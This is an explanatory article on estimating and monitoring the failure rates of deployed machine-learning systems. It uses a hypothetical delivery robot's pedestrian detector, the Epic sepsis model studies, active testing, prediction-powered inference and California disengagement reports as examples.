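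Correct labels matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose labellers mistake a lamp post for a pedestrian in one encounter out of 1,000, and the detector correctly ignores it each time. In 20,000 encounters, they would record 20 false misses alongside the 27 real ones. It is more dangerous for labellers to miss a real pedestrian. Both they and the detector may overlook a person in dark clothes on an unlit street, and then the detector's miss is never counted.

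The model must also stay the same during the test and afterwards. If the company retrains the detector after 2,000 clean encounters, it can't simply add another 995 and claim a miss rate below 0.1%, because no single version has passed the full test. It can use the earlier encounters as evidence for a prior, but then it has to argue that the two versions behave similarly.

Finally, the test encounters must have the same mix of conditions as those in use, or the company must know the real mix and weight the results to match. Suppose it tests 20,000 encounters in a dry May, with no rainy nights. It would expect about 18 misses, which would let it claim a miss rate below about 0.133% with 95% confidence. The true rate with rain included is 0.135%, so the claim would be false by the first wet month, even though the company had counted every miss correctly.

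## Why test results may not hold in an open environment

The claim, which the company had tested in a dry May, failed because of a *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the data engineers use to build or test a model and the data the model receives in use. Since the training and test sets usually come from one dataset, a low error rate on the test set shows only that the model performs well on new examples from the same source. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, a survey of the field by Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), therefore distinguishes this rate from the operational error, which is the model's error rate in the open world.

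A test result can stop applying in four ways. Known situations may become more or less common, the right answer for a situation may change, new situations may appear, or the company may update the detector or the software around it. If only the frequencies have changed, the company can work out its new miss rate from the old results. After any of the other changes, it has to do some labeling or testing again.

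### Familiar situations in new proportions

A *covariate shift* is a shift in which inputs change in frequency while the right answer for a given input stays the same. Suppose that autumn arrives and the robots' encounters become 50% dry days, 30% dry nights and 20% rainy nights:

| Situation | Miss rate | Misses a day, old mix | Misses a day, new mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.05% | 7 | 5 |
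| Dry night | 0.2% | 10 | 12 |
| Rainy night | 1% | 10 | 40 |
| All | | 27 | 57 |

The overall miss rate is now 0.50 × 0.05% + 0.30 × 0.2% + 0.20 × 1% = 0.285%, up from 0.135%. The detector does as well as before in each situation, but it misses more than twice as many people overall. The company's full claim, "fewer than 0.2%", specified the old mix of situations, so it is still true but no longer applies to what the robots are doing.

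This calculation requires all three miss rates, and a test in the old mix measures the most important one imprecisely. Of 20,000 test encounters, only about 1,000 would be on rainy nights. If the detector missed ten of those, the 95% confidence interval for the rainy-night rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Even if the company knew the other two rates exactly, the overall rate in the new mix could be anywhere from about 0.18% to 0.45%. The calculation also assumes that rainy nights in autumn are no harder for the detector than those in spring, although "rainy night" covers both drizzle and downpours.

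A model's error rate tends to rise when situations that were rare in its training data become common in use. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), this is because training tends to lower the average error by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. The report gives the example of a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital's patients and then used at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas. Thomas Dietterich adds in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025) that the statistical guarantees of learning theory cover only inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If actual use is concentrated where the training data were sparse, the error can be arbitrarily large.

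One remedy, which the National Academies recommend, is to set a target for each situation instead of for the average. A detector that missed at most 0.2% of pedestrians in each of the three situations would also miss at most 0.2% in any mix of them. The company's detector would have to miss four-fifths fewer pedestrians on rainy nights to meet this target.

### When the right answer changes

In a *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and right answers changes. Suppose people already ride electric scooters on the pavements, and the company's labelling guide counts riders as vehicles, which the detector should ignore. If the city then rules that delivery robots must give way to scooter riders as they do to people on foot, the right answer for a picture of a rider changes from "no pedestrian" to "pedestrian".

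If riders make up 0.5% of the encounters under the new rule and the detector ignores all of them, the miss rate rises from 0.135% to about 0.63%. The street looks the same as before, so the company could not discover the problem by comparing this week's camera images with last week's. Reweighting the old results wouldn't help either, because the old labels for riders are now wrong. But the company still has the images and can pay people to relabel the riders.

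Concept shift seems to be a minor concern in pedestrian detection, since the definition of a pedestrian rarely changes. It matters more in medicine, where experts revise the definitions of diseases and may use several definitions of the same disease at once.

### Situations that have not appeared yet

The National Academies describe many uses of machine learning as *open worlds*, in which a system will encounter new kinds of objects, vehicles or diseases even within its intended conditions. Testers cannot test for these in advance, but they can estimate how often new ones will appear.

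Suppose that the company logs a million encounters, which takes the fleet 50 days, and that people sort them into types, such as "adult with umbrella" or "child in animal costume". They find 400 types that occur exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, is that the chance of the next encounter being of an unseen type is about

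*N*₁ / *n* = 400 / 1,000,000 = 0.04%

where *N*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *n* is the number of observations. At 20,000 encounters a day, the company should expect about eight encounters a day of types that are not in its log.

A log contains information about the types of encounter missing from it. If we take each encounter out of the log in turn and check whether its type occurs among the other 999,999, we find that it doesn't for 400 of the million. Each of those 400 would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. If type *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that an encounter is of a type absent from *n* − 1 others is Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected number of types that occur exactly once in *n* encounters is *n* times this sum, so dividing the observed number of such types, *N*₁, by *n* estimates that chance.

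The estimate depends heavily on how people define the types. If they separate dinosaur costumes from dragon costumes, and green dinosaurs from purple ones, many more types will occur only once. If they make the types so narrow that every encounter is unique, the estimate is 100%. If they use only the three weather types from the table, no type occurs just once and the estimate is zero. The company should therefore fix its types before it counts, and choose distinctions that could plausibly affect a camera's performance.

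The estimate also assumes independent encounters and stable conditions. A log from June and July doesn't account for the number of costumes that will appear at Halloween, or for a kind of wheelchair that goes on sale next year. Clustered encounters can also distort the estimate. If 30 stilt-walkers pass one robot during a festival, their type appears 30 times in the log and adds nothing to *N*₁, even though the company effectively encountered stilt-walkers only once.

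Even when the assumptions hold, the detector may not miss all eight encounters. It may, for example, recognise a person in a strange hat. If the company measured its miss rate on a random sample of live encounters and conditions are stable, that rate already includes rare types in the right proportion. Unlisted types are a bigger problem in staged tests and simulations.

The Good–Turing estimate also doesn't measure severity. It is 0.04% whether all eight encounters were with people carrying unusual umbrellas or one was with somebody lying unconscious on the pavement, whom a robot could run over.

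### Whether a written domain closes the environment

The company might reply that its robots don't work in an open environment, because their operational design domain limits them to certain districts and a top speed and excludes snow. This is partly right. A robot that never goes out in snow doesn't need to detect people in snow, and the surroundings of an industrial robot can be fairly predictable. Engineers in many industries already depend on such limits when they write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Academies note that this approach works only if the system operates in environments similar to the ones its designers considered.

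However, the reply works only if the robot can recognise when it has left the domain. It can use satellite positioning to determine which district it is in and a wheel sensor to measure its speed, but weather is harder to detect. The National Academies discuss an automated car that is allowed to drive itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. The car needs computer vision to check for fog, and a learned fog detector makes errors like any other learned model.

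Suppose that the delivery company excludes fog from the domain, that the robots would have 200 encounters a day in fog if they kept going, and that a fog detector stops them before 95% of these. The other ten encounters still happen. If the pedestrian detector misses one person in five in fog, it will miss two people a day in conditions for which the company has no test results. The company could make the fog detector more sensitive, but then robots would also stop in clear weather. Both detectors use the same camera, so a dirty lens might hide both the fog and the pedestrian.

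The fog detector's measured error rate is valid only if the test included the kinds of fog that the robots will meet. Detectors that look for unfamiliar inputs in general depend on the same kind of assumption, and Dietterich warns that none is guaranteed to catch everything new. The National Academies conclude that developers cannot check these assumptions before deployment.

Recognising the boundary perfectly would still not provide a list of what lies inside it. Kuwajima and colleagues found no standard way to define the domain of a self-driving car, because there are too many types of road, traffic light and road user to count. One attempt at a list, CV-HAZOP, catalogues things that can go wrong in computer vision. It had 1,469 entries, all added by hand, when Kuwajima and colleagues described it. Combinations make the task much larger. Twenty yes-or-no attributes, such as "wet ground"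 or "carries an umbrella", give 1,048,576 combinations, more than there are encounters in the company's log.

Developers can partly address this problem by showing that performance changes little when conditions change. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025) extends AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments, so that developers must also argue before release that changes such as frost or dimmer light will leave performance "reasonably unaffected". This helps with changes that developers can anticipate. But the domain also includes the encounter with the child in the dinosaur costume, which nothing in the domain's description would have led anyone to test.

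### Evidence expires when the software changes

If new situations keep appearing, the company has to keep changing the detector. The National Academies call for an "outer loop", in which developers find new things, collect data on them and retrain the model. Dietterich says the design of such a system is never finished, and wants the whole design process kept on standby. But every retraining produces an untested detector, and earlier test results don't show whether it still handles familiar situations correctly.

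When engineers change one function in ordinary software, they can often work out which other parts depend on it and retest those. Kuwajima and colleagues contrast this with the "Change Anything Change Everything" principle in machine learning, under which retraining after even a small change alters the whole model, and engineers can't confine the effects to one part.

Suppose the company adds rainy-night pictures to its training data and turns version 12 of the detector into version 13. It retests only rainy nights, where the miss rate has fallen from 1% to 0.6%. Assuming the other two rates are unchanged, it calculates an overall rate of 0.115% in the original mix. But retraining has also raised the dry-day rate from 0.05% to 0.08%, so the true overall rate is 0.136%, slightly worse than before. The new version may still be the better choice for a rainy city, but the company can't tell without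 retesting the other conditions too.

The evidence can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. If the company raises the robots' top speed, they need more room to stop, so some reports that used to arrive in time are now too late and count as failures under the company's definition. A camera update that compresses images more strongly changes every input. New route-planning software may send the robots down busier streets, changing the mix of situations they encounter.

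The company can reuse some old evidence by running version 13 on the stored test images, whose labels are still correct, and looking closely at the encounters where the two versions disagree. This is quick and cheap, but images from the old camera can't be used to test a new one. If the company tries 20 versions on the same images and keeps the best, that version's score will be partly due to luck. If the company releases a new version every month and each fresh test takes three weeks, it has full evidence about the version on the streets for only about one week in four.

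### When people adapt to the system

People also change their behaviour because of the system. Pedestrians may keep their distance from the robots at first, and later step straight in front of them because the robots have always stopped. Teenagers may jump out at them for fun. By stopping reliably, the robots have then changed the mix of encounters they face, and a test from their first month no longer represents it.

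Adaptation can also hide failures. Dietterich gives the example of a car that must stay two metres away from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, the car has kept its two metres and records no problem, so its record looks better as people become more wary.

In hospitals the effect is stronger, because doctors use a prediction to choose a treatment, and the treatment affects whether the prediction comes true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how this can go wrong in both directions. In the first example, a hospital denies ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%. A model gives a patient with failing lungs and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as do similar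 patients. When engineers retrain the model on these records, it predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients, even if ECMO has improved since and would have saved some of them.

The other illustration is a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors act on the warning and prevent the drop, so the warning is recorded as a false alarm. A model that prompts very effective treatment could therefore look less accurate than a useless one. Both illustrations show why a change in measured accuracy after release is hard to interpret, but they aren't measurements, so they don't show how common the problem is.

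Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning some hospital units to use the model and others to work without it, then comparing patient outcomes. This tests whether the model helps patients, which matters more to them than its accuracy. But such a trial is expensive and can take years, and by then the model or the hospital may have changed.

### The Epic sepsis model

A model for predicting sepsis had several of these problems at once. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score and triggers an alert if the score is high enough. The usual measure of such a model is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give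 0.5.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, evaluated the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis during the rest of their stay. It also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

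The change of hospital explains only part of this, because the Michigan researchers also changed the definition of sepsis and what counted as success. Epic had built the model to predict sepsis as and when doctors recognised it. The researchers used a definition closer to that of the US public health authorities and ignored scores that came after a doctor had stepped in. Epic disputed the study, but the stricter test seems more useful, since a warning that arrives after treatment has begun is of little help.

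In a later comparison of hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, starting when each one switched to the new version. They then looked for the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

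| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one in all four systems, where the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But no single alert threshold suits all four. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. Wong and colleagues think the variation comes partly from where patients are when sepsis begins. The model did best in the two systems where most cases started in the emergency department, and cases that develop later in a hospital stay are harder to predict.

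Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the table also excludes patients who already had sepsis by then. At Michigan, they were 30% of all sepsis cases. The alerts may also have made the model look better than it was, because the study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt them to do so. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely, since sepsis rates did not change after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

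Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that kind of feedback by hiding the scores from doctors. They trained the second version on the Mass General Brigham hospitals' own records, ran it on 198,494 visits there, and checked the same scores against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under the one used in training, and 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition. This range is almost as large as the one between Michigan and MetroHealth, even though only the definition of sepsis changed.

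Dutta and colleagues also calculated the AUROC for each week from March to August 2024 and detected no drift. This was a favourable case, because they kept the model version fixed and tested it in the hospitals whose records it was trained on. The test was also short, lasting five and a half months and including no winter.

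## Estimating the failure rate from checked samples of live operation

Dutta and colleagues could follow a sepsis model week by week because hospital records eventually showed which patients had developed sepsis. In live operation, the delivery robots meet the real mix of weather, costumes and teenagers, so the company doesn't have to imitate it in a test. But the robots' logs don't show when the detector has missed somebody, so the company has to pay people to check a sample of encounters and estimate the miss rate from what they find.

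### A daily audit

The company starts by logging exposure: how far each robot drove, in what weather and light, and with which version of the detector. It can't use the detector's own reports as its list of encounters, because a missed pedestrian would not be on the list. So it stores the video, cuts it into ten-second clips and picks a tenth of the clips at random. People watch these, mark every pedestrian, and note whether the detector reported each one while the robot could still stop. A tenth of the clips should contain about 2,000 of the day's 20,000 encounters. (To keep the sums short, we can pretend from here on that the company picks encounters one at a time.)

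At the true miss rate of 0.135%, the auditors will find 2.7 misses on an average day. The *standard error*, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.00135 × 0.99865 / 2,000) ≈ 0.08 percentage points

which is more than half of the rate itself. On about one day in 15 the auditors will find no misses at all, and on about one day in 18 they will find six or more, which looks like a miss rate of at least 0.3%. If they find three, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.44%. One day's audit can therefore expose a disaster, such as a faulty camera update, but it can't settle whether the detector meets the claim of "below 0.2%".

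A month's audit can. If the misses over 30 days come out at their expected numbers, the results are:

| Situation | Encounters checked | Misses found | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 42,000 | 21 | 0.03% to 0.08% |
| Dry night | 15,000 | 30 | 0.14% to 0.29% |
| Rainy night | 3,000 | 30 | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| All | 60,000 | 81 | 0.11% to 0.17% |

The breakdown by situation matters because the overall failure rate can stay level while the rate rises in one situation and falls in another. The intervals are too narrow if misses come in clusters, as when a robot with a dirty lens misses a dozen people in an afternoon.

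### Checking more of the rainy nights

A purely random audit spends 1,400 of its 2,000 daily checks on dry days, where the detector hardly ever fails. The company knows the weather and light of each clip before anyone watches it, so it can check more rainy nights and weight the results, as it could in a test before release. If situation *h* makes up a share *W*ₕ of all encounters and the auditors check *n*ₕ of them, the estimated miss rate is Σ *W*ₕ*p̂*ₕ, and its variance (the square of the standard error) is

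Σ *W*ₕ² *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ

For a fixed number of checks, this is smallest when *n*ₕ is proportional to *W*ₕ√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)), a rule that survey statisticians call Neyman allocation.

| Situation | Checks, random audit | Misses expected | Checks, best allocation | Misses expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 1,400 | 0.7 | 984 | 0.5 |
| Dry night | 500 | 1.0 | 703 | 1.4 |
| Rainy night | 100 | 1.0 | 313 | 3.1 |
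| All | 2,000 | 2.7 | 2,000 | 5.0 |

The new allocation cuts the variance by about a quarter and the standard error from 0.082 to 0.071 percentage points. It also makes the rainy-night rate much less uncertain. The weights are essential because, without them, five misses in 2,000 checks would give an estimate of 0.25%, nearly twice the true rate.

To choose the allocation, the company has to guess the miss rates it is trying to measure. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, so last month's results are good enough to plan this month's audit.

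### Letting a second model choose what people check

Weather predicts only roughly where the detector fails. The company could also run a larger, slower model over the stored video each night and flag encounters where it finds a pedestrian the detector did not report. Suppose it flags 1% of encounters, or 200 a day, and these contain 80% of the misses. The auditors then check all 200, plus a random sample of 1,800 from the other 19,800.

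The auditors will now find about 22 misses a day instead of 2.7. Each miss among the flagged encounters counts once, and each miss among the others counts 11 times because the auditors checked only one in 11 of those. The standard error falls to about 0.044 percentage points, roughly half that of the random audit. Three-quarters of the remaining variance comes from misses that the larger model did not flag, which is another reason to worry about the two models sharing weak points.

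*Active testing* takes this further and gives every item its own chance of selection. In the version of Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, a tester has *N* unlabelled items, can afford to label *M* of them, and picks them one by one. If *q*ₘ is the probability with which the tester made the *m*-th pick, and *L*ₘ is the loss on that item (for the detector, 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise), the estimate is

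*R̂* = (1/*M*) Σ *v*ₘ*L*ₘ

*v*ₘ = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*ₘ) − 1)

The weight *v*ₘ corrects for some encounters being more likely to be picked than others. With *N* = 20,000 and *M* = 2,000, an encounter that had ten times the average chance of being picked first gets a weight of 0.19, and one that had a tenth of the average chance gets 9.1. If every remaining encounter is equally likely to be picked at each step, all the weights are 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary average. The formula is more complicated than dividing by the probability because the tester never picks the same encounter twice.

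Ideally, each item's chance of selection would be proportional to its expected loss. The losses are not known before the items are labelled, so in practice a second model, the *surrogate*, estimates how likely the first model is to be wrong on each item.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, even if the surrogate is poor. This requires random selection with known probabilities, some chance of selection for every item that could contain a failure, and correct labels. Kossen and colleagues set a minimum probability so that no weight could become enormous.

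In experiments on image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision on two simpler datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. When a standard neural network trained on only 250 images was used as its own surrogate, active testing did worse than random sampling, because images that the network got wrong with high confidence were not selected for labeling. A random forest, which is a quite different kind of model and needs less computation, was the best surrogate in the same experiment, apparently because it made different mistakes.

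The robots' misses are probably much rarer than the errors in those experiments, so large weights can distort the estimate more. With 2,000 checks, a single miss with a weight of ten would add 0.5 percentage points to the estimate, when the true rate is 0.135%. The company would have to combine checks from many days before it could trust the result.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation needed for active testing enough to make it practical for language models. The surrogate was a language model that was given a few labelled examples in its prompt and needed no further training. It could be much smaller than the model under test. For example, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters served as the surrogate for one with 70 billion. On four sets of sentences to classify, such as positive and negative film reviews,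 active testing lowered the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. These results come from older models on easy tasks, and active testing did less well with some surrogates on harder exam questions.

A company runs its audit once, so it can't see how much its estimate would vary if it repeated the audit. Berrada and colleagues estimated this variation by resampling the weighted losses from a single run 1,000 times and measuring the spread of the averages. Their approximate 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time, so they are useful but somewhat too narrow. The method has no theoretical guarantee because the choice of each sample can depend on earlier ones.

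### Correcting automatic labels with a few human ones

If the larger model is good at finding misses, the company may be tempted to let it label all 20,000 encounters and dismiss the auditors. The result would then contain every mistake that the larger model makes. *Prediction-powered inference* keeps the automatic labels but uses a random sample of human ones to measure and remove their average error:

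estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ)

Here *f* is 1 if the automatic labeller reports a miss and *y* is 1 if a person does. The first sum covers all *N* encounters and the second covers only the *n* that people checked.

Suppose the automatic labeller recognises 80% of the detector's misses and wrongly reports a miss in one of every 10,000 other encounters. The miss rate calculated from its labels alone would average 0.118%. People check 2,000 random encounters, and the miss rate from their labels is on average 0.017 percentage points higher than the rate from the automatic labels for the same encounters. Adding this difference brings the estimate back to 0.135%. The standard error is about 0.048 percentage points, compared with 0.082 for the human labels alone. To get the same precision without the automatic labels, people would have to check about 5,800 encounters a day.

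The estimate can be right on average even if the automatic labeller is inaccurate, provided that auditors check a random sample of the encounters it labelled and that it wasn't trained on their labels. A labeller trained on those labels would seem more accurate on the checked encounters than it is on the rest. The correction removes the labeller's errors but not the auditors'.

The saving depends on the automatic labeller's accuracy, which must be very high when failures are rare. If the labeller wrongly reports a miss in one encounter out of 1,000 instead of one out of 10,000, it is still right 99.9% of the time, but the standard error rises to 0.080 percentage points and nearly all the benefit disappears. The labeller then reports almost as many false misses as real ones, and the human sample is needed to estimate how many are false. Even with the more accurate labeller, people and the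 labeller would agree on all 2,000 encounters on almost half of the days. The correction on those days is zero, which gives very little information about the labeller's error rate, so the company should pool several weeks of data.

The same calculation works for AI agents. A company could have a language model judge every task that its agent completes, and have people review a random sample of a few hundred from start to finish, including the tool calls. Comparing the two sets of verdicts on those tasks would show how far to trust the language model's judgments.

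### Late and missing labels

An auditor can label a video clip within a day, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes late and missing labels as barriers to monitoring. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, reports that teams without labels often watch for changes in inputs or predictions instead. Such changes are only an indirect sign of how many answers are wrong.

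Delays in labeling can also bias an estimate if some kinds of clips take longer to label than others. Suppose the auditors finish the dry clips within a day but need a week for dark, rainy ones. An estimate from the labels available the next morning would average 0.09%, because it leaves out the rainy nights. The company should wait until a day's whole sample is labeled, or estimate the failure rate for each situation separately.

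*Selective labels* are harder to deal with. They exist only where a person or the system itself acted in a certain way. To save storage, the delivery company might keep video only from moments when the detector reported a pedestrian. Its auditors would then find no complete misses, however bad the detector was. Lenders have a similar problem, since they learn about repayment only from people whose loans they approved.

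Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, examine selective testing in hospitals, where doctors may confirm a diagnosis only in patients they decide to test. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of patients with a fever and 20% of those without, and that a hospital has 1,000 of each. Doctors test 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. They find 45 errors among 900 patients and 20 among 100, a raw error rate of 6.5%. To estimate the rate for all patients, we divide the errors found in each group by the fraction of that group tested. This gives 45/0.9 + 20/0.1 = 250 errors in 2,000 patients, which matches the true rate of 12.5%.

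Ulichney and Coston combine this weighting with a second one for the case where the model will move to a hospital with a different mix of patients:

expected loss in the new hospital = average over the old hospital's patients of (*p*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*x*)/*p*ₒₗₔ(*x*)) × (*D*/*π*(*x*)) × *L*

The first factor compares how common patients with features *x* are in the two hospitals. *D* is 1 if the old hospital has a label for the patient and 0 if not, *π*(*x*) is the chance that it labels a patient with features *x*, and *L* is the model's loss. In experiments with intensive-care records, a refined version of this estimate was closer to the true loss than estimates from methods that corrected only one of the two problems.

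The correction depends on four assumptions. Among patients with the same recorded features, whether a patient has a label at the old hospital must be unrelated to the outcome. The relation between features and outcomes must be the same in both hospitals. Every kind of patient must have some chance of a label. The old hospital must also have enough patients of each kind found in the new one. Nobody can check the first two assumptions from the data. If doctors test patients who "look ill" in a way that the records don't capture, the weights are wrong, and nobody can detect the error from the results. Ulichney and Coston note that prediction-powered inference doesn't handle labels missing because of past decisions either. Where it is safe and ethical, the surest remedy is to collect a few labels at random. For the delivery company, that means keeping a random share of all video, regardless of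 what the detector reported.

### Incident counts and wrong labels

Some companies count complaints or incidents instead of auditing. Such counts don't include how much the system was used, as with the collections of agent incidents that Pan and colleagues found, and they also depend on how many people report. The robots miss about 810 people a month. If one in 100 complains, the company gets about eight complaints. After a newspaper story about runaway robots, three in 100 might complain, and the count would triple even though the detector hadn't changed. A participant in the NIST workshops also objected that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Complaints are still worth reading, since one may describe a kind of failure that the auditors have never seen.

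An audit has the opposite weakness. It has a proper denominator, but its count of failures is only as good as its labels. Suppose auditors make errors 0.5% of the time in each direction: they record a miss in 0.5% of the encounters that the detector handled correctly, and overlook 0.5% of its real misses. The miss rate they should expect to report is

0.00135 × 0.995 + 0.99865 × 0.005 = 0.634%

or nearly five times the true rate. Of the 12.7 misses that they record on an average day, ten are false. The errors don't cancel, because there are about 740 successes for every miss, and so far more chances to record a false miss than to overlook a real one.

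If the company knows the auditors' error rate *e*, it can estimate the miss rate as *p* = (observed rate − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). But the estimate is very sensitive to *e*. If the company assumes 0.5% and the real error rate is 0.4%, it will calculate a miss rate of 0.03%. If the real error rate is 0.6%, it will calculate 0.24%. It would be better for a second person to review each recorded miss, which is only about 13 clips a day. This review won't find real misses that the first auditor overlooked. The company could look for those by having two people watch some clips independently, or by equipping a few robots with a second kind of sensor that works in the dark.

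Active testing can magnify labelling errors. When Berrada and colleagues used the larger Llama model as both the model under test and the surrogate, they got worse estimates in one test than from random sampling. Of the 136 film-review sentences on which the model had done worst, 67% had the wrong label. Removing these sentences solved the problem. The surrogate and the model probably agreed on the right answer, so these sentences were unlikely to be selected but had a large weight when they were. The smaller surrogate had worked well on the same data, so a more capable surrogate is not always better.

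### Whether the failure rate has fallen

A company that keeps fixing its model will want to know whether its failure rate has fallen, which is called reliability growth. The California disengagement reports of 2017 to 2019 can illustrate how to test for reliability growth, though they are far too old to describe today's self-driving cars.

Pan and colleagues added up each company's disengagements by month and fitted this model:

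*N*ₜ ~ Poisson(*x*ₜ · e^(*α* + *βt*))

*N*ₜ is the number of disengagements in month *t*, and *x*ₜ is the number of miles driven that month. The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events. The miles enter as a fixed multiplier, called an *offset*, so if a company drives twice as far in a month, the expected number of disengagements doubles while the rate per mile stays the same. The slope *β* measures the monthly change in this rate, and a negative slope means that reliability is improving.

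For Waymo the slope was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month, with a standard error of 0.011. The 95% interval ran from a fall of about 4% a month to about zero.

This standard error assumes that disengagements are independent. Pan and colleagues checked this assumption using the fact that the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. For each month they calculated (observed − expected)²/expected, then divided the sum by the number of months minus two, because they had fitted two parameters. The result, *φ*, should be near 1 if the assumption holds. For Waymo it was 2.03. This extra variation, called *overdispersion*, could arise if, for example, a new route or a software fault caused several disengagements in the same few weeks.

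The remedy is to multiply the standard error by √*φ*. Waymo's standard error rises from 0.011 to 0.016, and the interval for its monthly change now runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of 1%. Over the two years, that amounts to anything from a 70% fall in the rate to a rise of more than 25%, so Pan and colleagues could not distinguish Waymo's fall from no change. They recommend that a company with such a result keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, and both intervals stayed below zero after the same correction. Zoox's slope was slightly positive but too uncertain to interpret.

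An earlier analysis of the same reports was more favourable to Waymo. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) fitted three standard software reliability curves and a flexible one to the date of each disengagement and the mileage of each car. They concluded that Waymo's rate had fallen from nearly 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles to around 0.05.

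A halving lies well inside Pan and colleagues' widened interval, so the two analyses disagree mainly about how sure anyone can be. Hong and colleagues also checked for extra variation and found little sign that some cars had higher rates than others, but this check would not detect a bad month that affected the whole fleet. All three standard curves also assume that the rate eventually falls. The flexible curve, which doesn't assume this, fitted Waymo's data considerably better, although Hong and colleagues report that it showed the same general trend. On this evidence Waymo may well have improved, but Pan and colleagues' caution seems right.

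A failure rate estimated from little driving can be unreliable. For example, Hong and colleagues estimated that Pony AI's rate fell from ten disengagements per 1,000 miles to about 0.1. But all its disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little, so the estimated starting rate is highly uncertain.

The delivery company can use the same model with audited encounters in place of miles. Suppose a new version lowers the miss rate by a fifth, from 0.135% to 0.108%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with 95% confidence, the company would have to audit about 260,000 encounters for each version, which would take 130 days at 2,000 a day. If its misses are as overdispersed as Waymo's disengagements, it would need twice as many. A company that releases a new version every month can't audit that many encounters for any of them, so it can't use live audits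 to confirm each small improvement. It can instead measure the trend over many versions, or compare versions on the same stored clips.

### What practitioners say gets in the way

Many companies would struggle to run even the basic audit. For its report, NIST held three workshops in 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted the comments into themes, focusing mainly on systems that generate text or images. They list difficulties without showing how common each one is, but several directly affect the steps of an audit.

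Logging exposure is hard when a system runs across many servers, each with its own records. An employer may not know how much its staff use AI, because some use personal accounts. Sampling real use raises a privacy problem, since logs can contain personal data that a company may not legally share without consent. The delivery company's video of passers-by would raise the same problem.

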